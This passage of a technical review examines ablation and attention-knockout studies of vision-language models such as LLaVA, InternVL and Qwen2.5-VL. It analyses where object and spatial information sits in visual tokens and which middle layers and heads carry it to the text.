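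One likely reason is that the encoder has already mixed information between neighboring patches by the time their vectors reach the adapter, so the token next to a cup may well contain information about the cup. Imprecise outlines could have the same effect, because a patch that contains a sliver of the object might be missing from the list. The ring also shows surroundings that can help identify the object, such as a saucer under a cup.

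Replacing the ring alone would help distinguish these explanations. If that did little harm, as seems likely, the ring would matter only as a backup, and either set of tokens would be enough to name the object. In every published row, the replaced tokens include the object's own, so the results show that the model needs at least one of the two sets in most images, but not how the information is divided between them.

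Object size also affects the result. For an object of 12.6 tokens, the ring adds 20.8 neighbouring tokens, more than the object itself contains. The ring is proportionally smaller for a large object, so the object's own tokens would probably account for most of the damage.

### What the filter does to the conclusion

Without the noise test, the dataset would have included many objects that LLaVA can identify from the rest of the scene. Ablating their tokens would have changed little, so the tokens would have seemed unimportant even if they fully represented the objects. Excluding these objects raises the failure rates, so 71.79% is not an estimate for ordinary photographs. The finding applies to objects that LLaVA cannot identify from context alone.

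The filter kept only images where the model failed to name the object once the object's pixels were removed. If the model still names the object when the object's tokens are ablated instead, the remaining tokens presumably contain information from those pixels, which only the encoder could have put there.

This inference has a weak point, because noise and a mean token give the model different evidence. The model may describe a patch of noise or take it as a sign that no cup is there, whereas a mean token is closer to no evidence at all. The model might therefore be unable to guess an object from context when noise covers it, but able to when mean tokens replace it. Such an object would pass the filter, and the model would still identify it after the ablation, even if no information had spread.

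### Why only three register tokens were removed

The register tokens in this experiment are ordinary patch tokens with very long vectors, unlike the extra learned registers in some DINO encoders. Neo and colleagues replaced an average of only 3.1 per image because few tokens have lengths more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the lengths were normally distributed, about 13 of the 576 tokens would pass this threshold, but a few extreme values inflate the standard deviation, so only those few pass.

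*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured token lengths directly in the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most tokens had a length below 60, and typically three to five per image had a length above 100. The ablation therefore removed most of the register tokens, so the small number of replaced tokens is not a flaw. It rules out the idea that LLaVA needs register tokens to recognise a small object.

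The long tokens may matter for other questions. Luo and colleagues blocked all exchange of information between the visual tokens inside the language model and decoded each token into words. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the long tokens yielded words related to the main subject far more often than other tokens. The researchers also ran the model on 600 pairs of images and questions, using only the long tokens or only the others. With the long tokens alone, the model did well on questions about simple images as a whole. Leaving them out improved its performance on questions about details in crowded images.

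The objects in the ablation study filled a few per cent of the picture, and the filter excluded any that the model could infer from the rest of the scene. Both choices favour local information. Register tokens might have played a larger role if the task had been to identify the type of scene or the main subject of a portrait.

Neo and colleagues came across another kind of global information in the background. When they decoded the language model's late layers at the visual positions of a picture of apples, some background positions gave numbers, as though the model had counted the apples there. Replacing those visual tokens with the mean hardly changed the description. Some of the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so the language model must have produced them itself from the other tokens.

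### Replacing the object with a word

The same design works on video. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CircuitProbe*, applied it to image-trained and video-trained versions of LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. They used a mean token from 10,000 ImageNet images and questions about which object a person in the video handles. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the object visible and incorrectly with it masked. The table shows the percentage of open questions that each model still answered correctly.

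| Tokens replaced | Average number | LLaVA-NeXT, images | LLaVA-NeXT, video | LLaVA-OneVision, images | LLaVA-OneVision, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register tokens | 13 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 84.7 | 90.3 |
| Random | 100 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Random | 900 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 85.3 | 90.4 |
| Object | 354 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 60.8 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 476 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 33.6 | 52.6 |

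Object tokens again matter most. The control results for the OneVision models are odd, though, because the image-trained version lost about 15 points whether Zhang and colleagues replaced 13 register tokens, 100 random tokens or 900. Missing information is unlikely to explain a loss that doesn't grow with the number of tokens replaced. Every model starts at 100% because the questions were selected that way, so a disturbance that changes an uncertain answer can only lower the score, and some of these answers were probably uncertain to begin with.

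Zhang and colleagues then replaced all of the object's visual tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel", instead of the mean token. Accuracy on open questions recovered from 17.3% to 82.9%, whereas a wrong name made it worse than the mean token did. A word embedding is even more unusual at a visual position than the mean token, so the damage from the mean token seems to come mostly from the loss of the object's identity rather than from the unusual input. The recovery is weaker evidence about how visual tokens represent a towel, since the word also supplies the answer.

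### From naming an object to drawing a box around it

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) extended the experiment to localisation, in which the model has to give the coordinates of a box around an object. They tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and InternVL3.5 with 8 billion.

They used a more careful control than a patch of noise. They started with COCO's validation images, corrected faulty labels, and selected objects that cover between 0.4% and 60% of the picture and are the only one of their kind in it. For each object, they used an inpainting program to make a copy of the image with the object erased and a plausible background in its place. They kept an object only if all three models identified it in the original and none did in the copy, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images.

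The localisation score is the percentage of boxes whose intersection over union (IoU) with the true box passes a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. For classification, the model had to list all the objects in the image from COCO's set of categories, and the answer counted as correct if it included the right one. The researchers avoided yes/no questions because these led the models to report the erased object in 56–70% of the inpainted copies, compared with 27–45% for lists.

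Like Neo and colleagues, they replaced visual tokens with an ImageNet mean just before the language model. The controls replaced 8% of all tokens in LLaVA, the same share as the object, and 16% in InternVL, where the object takes up slightly less. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B, localisation | LLaVA-7B, classification | InternVL3.5, localisation | InternVL3.5, classification |
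|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 | 58.10 | 72.64 | 83.30 |
| Object without its outermost tokens | 31.73 | 55.29 | 72.35 | 81.85 |
| Object | 5.92 | 19.44 | 11.27 | 33.19 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 0.73 | 11.25 | 3.77 | 23.71 |
| Highest gradients | 15.84 | 43.95 | 16.21 | 71.00 |
| Random | 35.09 | 56.58 | 70.46 | 83.02 |
| Register tokens | 35.07 | 59.48 | 72.64 | 83.41 |

The absolute drops are hard to compare across columns because the starting scores differ widely. LLaVA-7B listed only 58.10% of the objects, although the filter was supposed to keep objects it recognises, so the filter must have used a different or more lenient criterion. Relative to their intact scores, the models are more alike: LLaVA-7B lost 67% of its classification score and 83% of its localisation score, and InternVL lost 60% and 84%. In both models, losing the object's tokens impaired drawing a box around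 the object more than naming it.

Replacing adjacent tokens as well did less additional damage here than in the first study. These objects are larger, covering about 46 of LLaVA's tokens on average, and replacing those tokens alone removed most of the information the model needed.

The row for the object's interior is perhaps the most informative. Replacing all of an object's tokens except the outermost layer lowered LLaVA-7B's scores by only about three points, and InternVL's by less. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this to mean that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. That is true of the full object mask, but this row also shows that the interior is dispensable as long as the outermost layer remains. Small objects dilute the result somewhat, because an object two tokens wide has no interior, so nothing in that image is replaced and it counts as undamaged.

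Replacing tokens with high gradients harmed localisation much more than classification. On a second dataset, Pascal VOC, it reduced InternVL's localisation score from 85.78% to 27.00%, about as low as replacing the object tokens did (26.35%). Classification stayed at 89.34% after the high-gradient tokens were replaced, but fell to 52.94% after the object tokens were replaced. The object's own tokens are therefore the clear bottleneck for naming it, though other tokens may also matter for placing a box around it.

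### Shuffling the tokens

Mean ablation removes a token's content but leaves its place in the sequence occupied, whereas shuffling keeps all the vectors and changes their order. Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled either all the visual tokens or only those within the object's mask.

| | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation, intact (%) | 35.34 | 46.98 | 72.64 |
| Localisation, all tokens shuffled (%) | 1.90 | 0.30 | 4.70 |
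| Localisation, object tokens shuffled (%) | 35.30 | 45.20 | 37.70 |
| Classification, intact (%) | 58.10 | 65.30 | 83.30 |
| Classification, all tokens shuffled (%) | 62.42 | 67.04 | 81.19 |
| Classification, object tokens shuffled (%) | 58.44 | 65.21 | 83.15 |

Models list the objects in a picture about as well when its visual tokens are shuffled, and the LLaVA models did slightly better. The tokens therefore work as an unordered collection for this task. Localisation collapses, however, which shows that the models get an object's position mostly from its tokens' place in the sequence. If each vector encoded its own coordinates and the language model relied on them, shuffling would do little harm.

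Based on the row for object tokens, Schaumlöffel and colleagues proposed that the models treat an object as a container, meaning that its tokens mark out a region and their arrangement inside it hardly matters. They supported this by copying random object tokens into the one or two rings around an object to enlarge it. The predicted boxes grew to match, even though the added area made no visual sense.

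The shuffling result supports this well for LLaVA but not for InternVL. The paper's summary describes localisation as dropping "only slightly", but InternVL's score falls from 72.64% to 37.70%, a loss of nearly half. The summary compares this with shuffling everything, which would make any drop look modest.

The scoring offers one possible explanation. If every box passed the 0.5 threshold and none passed 0.7, the score would be 33.3%. LLaVA-7B's intact score of 35.34% may therefore come mostly from rough boxes, which the model can still produce when the object's tokens are jumbled within their region. InternVL's higher score requires precise boxes, which may depend on tokens for particular edges or corners of the object. Scrambling those tokens could make the boxes rough even if the model still locates the object. InternVL also merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, so a misplaced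 token covers a larger part of the object. The score at each threshold could separate these possibilities, which the average over all three can't do.

### Knowing where an object is without its tokens

Answering a question about how two objects are arranged depends much less on their tokens than giving the coordinates of one object does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, used the same kind of mean token on 614 photographs of two household objects. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the objects' bounding boxes and, in a question with four options, for the spatial relation between them.

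| Tokens replaced in Qwen2.5-VL | Localisation of the first object (%) | Localisation of the second object (%) | Correct relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.53 | 86.64 | 96.11 |
| First object | 19.60 | 86.32 | 94.79 |
| First object and adjacent tokens | 2.55 | 84.69 | 89.74 |
| Second object | 84.31 | 25.57 | 95.77 |
| Second object and adjacent tokens | 83.28 | 4.34 | 92.83 |

The model could no longer draw a box around the first object, but it gave the right relation in nearly 95% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't need a precise location to judge the relation. They also tested LLaVA-1.5, but the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right relation in only 24.82% of the intact images. That is chance level with four options, so there was no above-chance accuracy for ablation to reduce.

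Their conclusion about precise boxes is sound. It is less clear how the model still recovers the rough layout, though mean ablation itself may help explain it. Replacing an object's tokens with identical copies of one vector leaves a conspicuous patch exactly where the object was, and the model might infer that the missing mug is there. The remaining object is also a clue, because if the photograph contains two things and the plate is on the right, the mug is probably on the left.

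Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence for a third explanation in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. They replaced the tokens of the two outer squares with tokens from a second picture in which squares of the same colours were on opposite sides. Each position kept its colour but received vectors from the opposite side of a picture. If a square's own tokens held its order in the row, the answer should have switched to the other colour.

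Exchanging only the squares' own tokens did not reliably switch the model's answer, but the answer changed when Cui and colleagues exchanged the whole vertical strip around each square, four tokens wide. A linear probe trained on the objects' tokens also recognised left, middle and right in the empty background above and below them. The encoder had evidently spread the layout over the background, where replacing an object's tokens leaves it intact. The researchers found the same pattern in five models from three families, although the cleanest tests used simple synthetic pictures.

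This qualifies the first experiment. The ablations of LLaVA showed that information about what an object is sits at or near its position. But information about how objects are arranged can be spread across almost the whole grid, so replacing a few dozen tokens will miss it.

### InternVL's two views of the same image

InternVL provides an unusually clear example of one group of tokens compensating for the loss of another. It cuts a photograph into high-resolution tiles (Schaumlöffel and colleagues allowed up to six) and adds a reduced copy of the whole picture, with 256 visual tokens for each tile and for the copy. Every object therefore appears in both the global view and at least one tile. The researchers replaced the object's tokens in the global view alone, in the tiles alone, and in both.

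| Object tokens replaced in | Localisation lost (points) | Classification lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Local tiles | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Global view | 36.4 | 9.5 |
| Sum of the two separate losses | 46.1 | 16.1 |
| Both views at once | 61.4 | 50.1 |

Replacing both views causes a larger loss than the two separate losses combined, and for classification the loss is three times as large. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe this as "strong synergy rather than redundancy", but a simple count shows redundancy, at least on average.

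Take the objects that the intact model gets right. Let $g$ be the share that it loses only when the global view goes, $l$ the share that it loses only when the local view goes, and $b$ the share that needs both views, so that losing either one is fatal. Let $r$ be the share for which either view is enough, so that the model fails only when both are gone. If replacing tokens never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the three losses are

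$$\Delta_{\text{global}} = g + b, \qquad \Delta_{\text{local}} = l + b, \qquad \Delta_{\text{both}} = g + l + b + r$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_{\text{global}} - \Delta_{\text{local}} = r - b$$

Synergy in the usual sense, where the views together achieve something neither can achieve alone, corresponds to $b$ and makes the difference negative, while redundancy corresponds to $r$ and makes it positive. The difference is 34.0 points for classification and 15.3 for localisation. So for at least 34 of every 100 test objects, InternVL could name the object from either view alone, but not with neither.

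The researchers' explanation of a related result fits this reading. Widening the replaced region in a single view did little further harm because, they argue, the intact view still provides enough evidence. They are right that the views contribute differently to localisation, where the global view matters almost four times as much. The coordinates refer to the whole picture, which only the global view shows in full in one grid.

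Averages also hide a synergy between the global and local tokens for small objects (under 32 × 32 pixels). Replacing the global tokens lowered localisation of these objects by 64.8%, and replacing the local ones lowered it by 54.3%. These losses add up to 119.1%, so at least 19.1% must be cases that fail when either view is missing. A small object may cover only a token or two in the global view, which is enough to place it roughly but perhaps not to recognise it. For large objects, replacing the global tokens lowered localisation by 26.1%, while replacing the local ones improved it by 6.5%.

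Had the researchers replaced tokens in only one view at a time, InternVL would have seemed to need neither view much for classification.

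## Replacing activity inside the language model

Replacing a visual token at the language model's input removes its content from every layer that follows. Replacing a layer's output removes less, because the residual stream keeps whatever earlier steps have put there. Suppose that the attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to $L$ all take their mean values at image position $i$. The stream after layer $L$ is then

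$$z_i^{L} = z_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\bar a^{\,l} + \bar m^{\,l}\right)$$

The ablation leaves the visual token $z_i^0$ intact. It replaces only what the language model would have added to the token, using the same constant vector at every image position. Layer $L+1$ can still use the token if it can do so without the language model's earlier processing.

### What the text positions can still read

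Chowdhury and colleagues use this kind of replacement to study Qwen and LLaVA models. They overwrite more than the two outputs in the equation above. In an attention layer, each position produces a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and values are the vectors that a head passes on. At the image positions, the researchers replace all three with their means, along with the output of attention's final linear map and the outputs of the three linear maps in the MLP.

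Replacing the values matters a great deal. A head at text position $t$ adds up values from image positions and text positions, and with the same mean value $\bar v$ at every image position the sum becomes

$$\sum_{i\in\text{image}}\alpha_{ti}\,\bar v+\sum_{j\in\text{text}}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j \;=\; \alpha_t^{\text{image}}\,\bar v+\sum_{j\in\text{text}}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j$$

where $\alpha_t^{\text{image}}$ is the total weight on the image. The head receives the same vector from the dog's head as from the grass. In a replaced layer, then, the text positions can't read anything about this particular picture from the image positions. The paper describes the method as skipping visual computation, but it also cuts the connection from image to text in that layer.

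### Sweeps from both ends

The researchers computed the means from 100 training examples and measured accuracy on 100 others. The forward sweep adds one layer at a time starting from the first, and the backward sweep does the same starting from the last. They ran each sweep replacing activity at the image positions only, at the text positions only, and at both, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT.

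Because the values are blocked, forward and backward sweeps test different things. After a forward sweep up to layer $L$, the text positions can read the image only in the layers above $L$, where they receive visual tokens that the language model has not yet processed. In a backward sweep from layer $L$, any image information the text positions use must come from the layers before $L$, so later processing at the image positions cannot affect them.

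Accuracy changed little when the researchers replaced image activity over a substantial range of early or late layers, but it fell sharply once that range extended into the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, the sensitive layers are roughly 14 to 21. Evidently, the middle layers can use visual tokens that the early layers have barely processed, and by the late layers the text positions already contain most of the information needed for a short answer.

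Replacing text activity, alone or together with image activity, did damage across most of the layers. Chowdhury and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the redundancy belongs mainly to the visual stream, but part of the contrast follows from the architecture. The text positions include the one that predicts the answer, so replacing text activity in the last layers removes the final steps of the prediction. Image positions can affect the answer only when a text position reads them. In a backward sweep, image activity would therefore look more redundant than text activity even if the model processed both streams equally thoroughly in its middle layers.

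### Skipping the layers that a mean can replace

If a stored mean does as well as the computed activity, the model need not compute it. Chowdhury and colleagues turned the sweeps into a method for running models faster. Given a tolerance $\tau$, they look for the longest stretch of layers from each end for which

$$\text{Acc}(L) \ge (1-\tau)\,\text{Acc}_0$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the intact model's accuracy on the validation questions. They then skip the seven linear maps at the image positions in both stretches. The table gives averages over eight test sets at a tolerance of 3%.

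| Model | Intact accuracy (%) | Accuracy with layers replaced (%) | Share of accuracy kept (%) | Fewer operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 64.1 | 60.1 | 94 | 59 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 69.3 | 65.7 | 95 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.9 | 73.1 | 95 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9 | 75.3 | 94 | 44 |

The paper reports that the model kept 94% of its accuracy overall, with 55% fewer operations and 22% less time per question. The accuracy loss of about 6% is twice the tolerance. Two features of the selection help explain this. The researchers tested the early stretch and the late stretch separately and then combined them, so losses can add up. With 100 validation questions and an intact accuracy of 85%, a tolerance of 3% allows two extra errors, which is well within the noise.

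The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Model and test | Tolerance | Accuracy (%) | Fewer operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, WhatsUp (COCO subset) | 3% | 57.6 → 51.1 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, WhatsUp (COCO subset) | 3% | 84.8 → 85.0 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScienceQA | 3% | 75.2 → 64.8 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, POPE | 3% | 87.5 → 85.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, POPE | 5% | 87.5 → 52.6 | 57 |
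| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | 3% | 77.3 → 72.5 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | 5% | 77.3 → 18.2 | 17 |

The LLaVA result on WhatsUp is weak evidence about where spatial information is processed. The intact model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it was hardly using the picture. Almost any replacement therefore keeps accuracy within the tolerance, and the procedure removed 89% of the operations. A layer can look dispensable in a sweep because the model was bad at the task. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a much better test because it is good at this task, and it lost no accuracy with 60% fewer operations.

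The edge of the sensitive band can be abrupt. On POPE, raising the tolerance from 3% to 5% removed only another 7% of the original operations, but accuracy fell to about the level of guessing yes or no. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, the procedure found few layers to skip. The drop to 18.2% is suspicious because the reported number of operations is the same at 3% and 5%. A higher tolerance can only add layers to the replaced set, so the same layers should be replaced in both rows. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two selections came from different validation runs.

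The researchers then trained small adapters (extra weights added to the linear maps) on 100 examples, with the means still in place. At a tolerance of 3%, this raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 52.4% to 58.9%, close to the intact model's 60.1%. On CV-Bench, a set of questions about space and depth, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 62.8%, above the intact model's 59.8%. The adapters must have taught the model something about the benchmark as well as making up for the missing activity. Still, the recovery shows that a trained model can depend on a layer that it could do without after slight retraining.

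### Blocking the path from object to answer

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions without replacing any activations. The researcher sets the attention scores between those positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights grow to sum to 1. Researchers use knockout to trace how information moves between positions, whereas they use mean ablation of visual tokens to find where the information is.

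Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 their open questions, such as "What is on the bed?". They stopped the last position, which predicts the answer, from attending to chosen visual tokens in about ten consecutive layers at a time. The table gives performance relative to the intact model, where 1.00 means no change.

| Visual tokens blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
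|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking the object had the largest effect in layers 15 to 24. Blocking the rest of the picture had an effect only in the first ten layers, which Neo and colleagues attribute to the model processing context early. With 100 images, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

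Replacing the object and adjacent tokens with a mean left 13% of the open questions correct, whereas blocking the last position from reading them in every layer (last column) left 67%. For roughly half of the questions, then, the model needed the object's tokens, but the last position did not need to read them directly. The information must have reached the last position through other positions, either question words or other visual tokens.

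Basu and colleagues had suggested that LLaVA gathers visual information in the last visual tokens before using it. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from all the other visual tokens to these last tokens, which form the bottom row of the image, and performance stayed at 1.00 in every window of layers. The information therefore more likely passes through the question words.

### Image content in the question tokens

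Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, tested the question words directly. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe about 80 COCO photographs and blocked the image from either the prompt's text or the generated text. GPT-4 then listed the objects in the original and altered descriptions and matched the two lists. The F1 score combines the share of original objects that remain in the altered description with the share of objects in the altered description that were in the original. Even nearly unchanged descriptions score only about 0.8, because it is often unclear what counts as the same object.

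| Attention blocked in all layers | F1 |
|---|---|
| From the generated text to the image | 0.4 |
| From the question text to the image | 0 |

When the generated text was cut off from the image, the model could only use image information that the prompt's text positions had already picked up. It still correctly identified pigeons and a cat in a sink, but it left out some details and got others wrong. For example, its description of a marine omitted his smartphone and water bottle and called his white cap black. The words "describe the image" contain none of this information, so their positions must have picked up a rough summary of the scene.

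The zero is harder to interpret. In the published examples, the model apologised and said it could not describe images, although the generated text still had full access to the picture. The blocked positions probably included the last one in the prompt. If so, the model had to choose its first word without any sign of an image, which makes "I'm sorry" a reasonable start, and the later words follow from it. Starting the answer with "The image shows", as Neo and colleagues did with "It is a", would have shown whether the model needs the summary in the question tokens.

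Kaduri and colleagues also measured how much information the summary holds. They kept the internal vectors from the request for a description and asked new yes/no questions about the image. Accuracy was 84.8% for the full model, 61.0% with only the prompt's text vectors, 62.4% with only the 2% of image tokens that received the most attention, and 77.2% with both. Guessing gives 50%. The two sources evidently complement each other, with the text positions holding a coarse account of the scene and the image positions holding the details.

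### Models with a single gate

In the models discussed so far, many visual tokens pass information to the text. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that in Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch to produce both text and images, this information passes mainly through the marker that signals the end of the image. The marker comes after the last image token, so it can attend to the whole picture.

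The researchers looked for tokens that receive much of the text's attention and also carry information about the image's content. They measured the second property by how often a token's nearest neighbours, among the vectors for other images, came from images of the same ImageNet class. In Chameleon's 7-billion-parameter version, this overlap rose above 0.4 for the end marker, while the ordinary image tokens lost their class information after about layer 10. The last token of the image received 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image in the middle and final layers, but its overlap was close to zero, so selecting a token by attention weights alone would have led to the wrong one.

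Knockout confirmed the marker's role in Chameleon and Emu3, where blocking the text's attention to that one token hurt captions more than blocking its attention to all the image tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, which build on existing language models, image information instead reached the text through many image tokens.

Under this arrangement, replacing activity at the ordinary image positions should do little harm once the end marker has absorbed the image information. A mean-activation sweep might then make the image seem irrelevant from a fairly early layer, depending on whether the researcher counted the marker as an image position or a text position.

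### Agreement on the middle layers

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked all text after the image from attending to an object's tokens, four layers at a time. Both naming and locating the object suffered most when they blocked attention in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and in the middle to late layers of InternVL3.5. The next table lists their head-by-head results alongside the other experiments.

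| Model | Layers in total | Intervention | Layers with the largest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | Mean activity at the image positions (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 14–21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Object blocked from the last position (Neo and colleagues) | 15–24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Image blocked from the text (Kaduri and colleagues) | 4–20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Single heads restored (Schaumlöffel and colleagues) | 11–16 |
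| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | Single heads restored (Schaumlöffel and colleagues) | 16–22 |
| InternVL2-76B | 80 | Image blocked from the text (Kaduri and colleagues) | 20–40 |

These methods all place the transfer of information from image to text in the middle layers. In InternVL2-76B, access to the image in layers 20 to 40 alone was enough for F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.81, about as high as the measure goes. The agreement is meaningful because the methods disturb the network in different ways. Knockout gives the remaining positions extra attention weight, while mean ablation leaves a constant vector in place of the original activity.

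The range for LLaVA-1.5 starts earlier when the researchers block all the text than when they block only the last position. This could be because information from the picture reaches the question words first, and the last position then collects details partly from those words and partly from the object's own tokens. Kaduri and colleagues found that in the middle layers of InternVL2-76B, a generated word's attention peaked within one token of the object it named for almost 73% of the small details they checked.

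### Short answers and full descriptions

The sweeps by Chowdhury and colleagues mostly score very short answers. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) compared short answers with descriptions by deleting every image position after a chosen layer and letting the model continue with text alone. Multiple-choice answers survived fairly early deletion, but captions changed drastically and approached the originals only when the image stayed available into the later layers. Unlike a short answer, which takes one decision, a description requires the model to use the image repeatedly. The late layers that Chowdhury and colleagues could skip may therefore matter more when the model has to write a paragraph.

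Kaduri and colleagues tested descriptions and found that blocking the image after layer 40 of 80 hardly changed which objects the model mentioned. This is compatible with the result from Ghosh and colleagues if the late layers affect the choice of words more than the choice of objects. Ghosh and colleagues measured the similarity of whole captions, which depends on both.

In a second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues combined the image vectors from an early layer with the text vectors from a later one and ran the rest of the network on the mixture. The captions kept almost exactly the same meaning, even with a large gap between the layers. The reverse swap, with old text vectors, did more damage as the gap grew. The first result fits the forward sweep, in which the middle layers could still use nearly unprocessed visual tokens. Swaps into the late layers are weaker evidence, because by then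 little more information moves from the image to the text, and almost any image vectors might work.

### The heads that carry an object's location

Within the middle layers, few attention heads do most of the work. Schaumlöffel and colleagues looked for them with 50 pairs of images, each consisting of an original photograph and a copy with the object erased. They ran the model on the copy but gave one head the output it had produced for the original, at all the prompt's positions. They then measured perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the correct answer a high probability. The head's mediation fraction is

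$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{erased}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{erased}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

If the correct box has a perplexity of 9 without the object and 1 with it, and restoring one head lowers it to 7, that head closes a quarter of the gap.

Almost all heads scored near zero, and even fewer scored high for localisation than for classification. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the two sets of high-scoring heads as largely distinct, since the top ten lists share only two heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. However, the top 50 lists in LLaVA-7B share 20 heads. Two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share between two and three on average. If both sets came only from the 192 heads in layers 11 to 16, they would share 13 on average, so much of the overlap may reflect that both tasks use the same layers.

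The researchers then ranked the heads and set the outputs of a growing share of them to zero. Removing the localisation heads lowered localisation much more than removing the same number of low-scoring heads. Removing the classification heads also seriously harmed localisation, which the researchers take to mean that the model identifies an object before determining its extent. A simpler explanation is that the two sets of heads overlap, since removing the top 50 classification heads in LLaVA-7B also removes 20 of the top 50 localisation heads. Repeating the test with the shared heads left in place would distinguish between these explanations. Mean ablation, which keeps each head's average output, would also be a fairer test than zeroing. Zeroing low-scoring heads had little effect, which is some evidence that the damage doesn't come from zeroing itself, but many of those heads are in other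 layers.

### Heads for kinds of reasoning

Jiang and colleagues ablated attention heads associated with particular reasoning functions, such as arithmetic or recalling facts. For each function, they selected the 10% of heads with the most accurate linear probes. In one variant, they replaced these heads' activations with the mean from a function that relies on the other modality, for instance a language function in place of a visual one.

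The effect of replacing head activity with the mean varied widely between functions in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With mean activity in the decision-making heads, the model kept only 6.25% of its correct answers, close to the 3.13% it kept with near-zero activity. In the heads for recalling visual knowledge, it kept 66.67% with mean activity and 75.76% with near-zero activity. In the heads for understanding information in text, it kept 35.19% and 62.96%, respectively.

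As a control, suppressing random heads to near-zero activity left 70.97% of answers about colour, shape and size correct, compared with 12.9% when the selected heads were suppressed. For arithmetic, the figures were 65.85% and 0%. The table comparing replacement values doesn't include random heads, so the claim that the selected heads matter when their activity is replaced with its mean still lacks a control.

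The evidence is also strongest in the one model on which the researchers compared the replacements. They suppressed the object-recognition heads on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and the arithmetic heads on CLEVR-Math, which asks for sums about pictures of simple shapes.

| Model | OK-VQA (%) | CLEVR-Math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
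| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |

The paper reports a significant drop across all models, but only three of these eight cells have large drops. Two smaller Gemma models changed by at most three points.

Only some failures look specific to the function of the ablated heads. After object-recognition heads were ablated, one model overlooked a bowl of soup and mentioned only the sandwich beside it. After heads for understanding text were ablated, another answer was just "Your answer here", copied from the prompt. A score of zero can therefore mean that the model has stopped following instructions rather than lost the ability to understand the question.

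Suppressing part of a generative model can also cause later errors through the text it generates. Jiang and colleagues had the model answer a chain of questions and fed each answer into the next prompt. When they suppressed the heads for recalling facts, the model correctly answered only 16.67% of the later arithmetic questions that the intact model had answered correctly. Some of that loss comes from the suppressed heads and some from the wrong facts in the prompt.

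### When later components compensate

Self-repair can hide the damage from an ablated head or layer, because later components contribute more to the correct answer than they did in the intact run.

Language models provide the clearest examples of networks compensating for removed parts. When Wang and colleagues removed the GPT-2 heads that copy the right name into a sentence, other heads copied it instead. McGrath and colleagues found that later attention layers compensated for an ablated one. Their model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training, so it had not learned to compensate that way.

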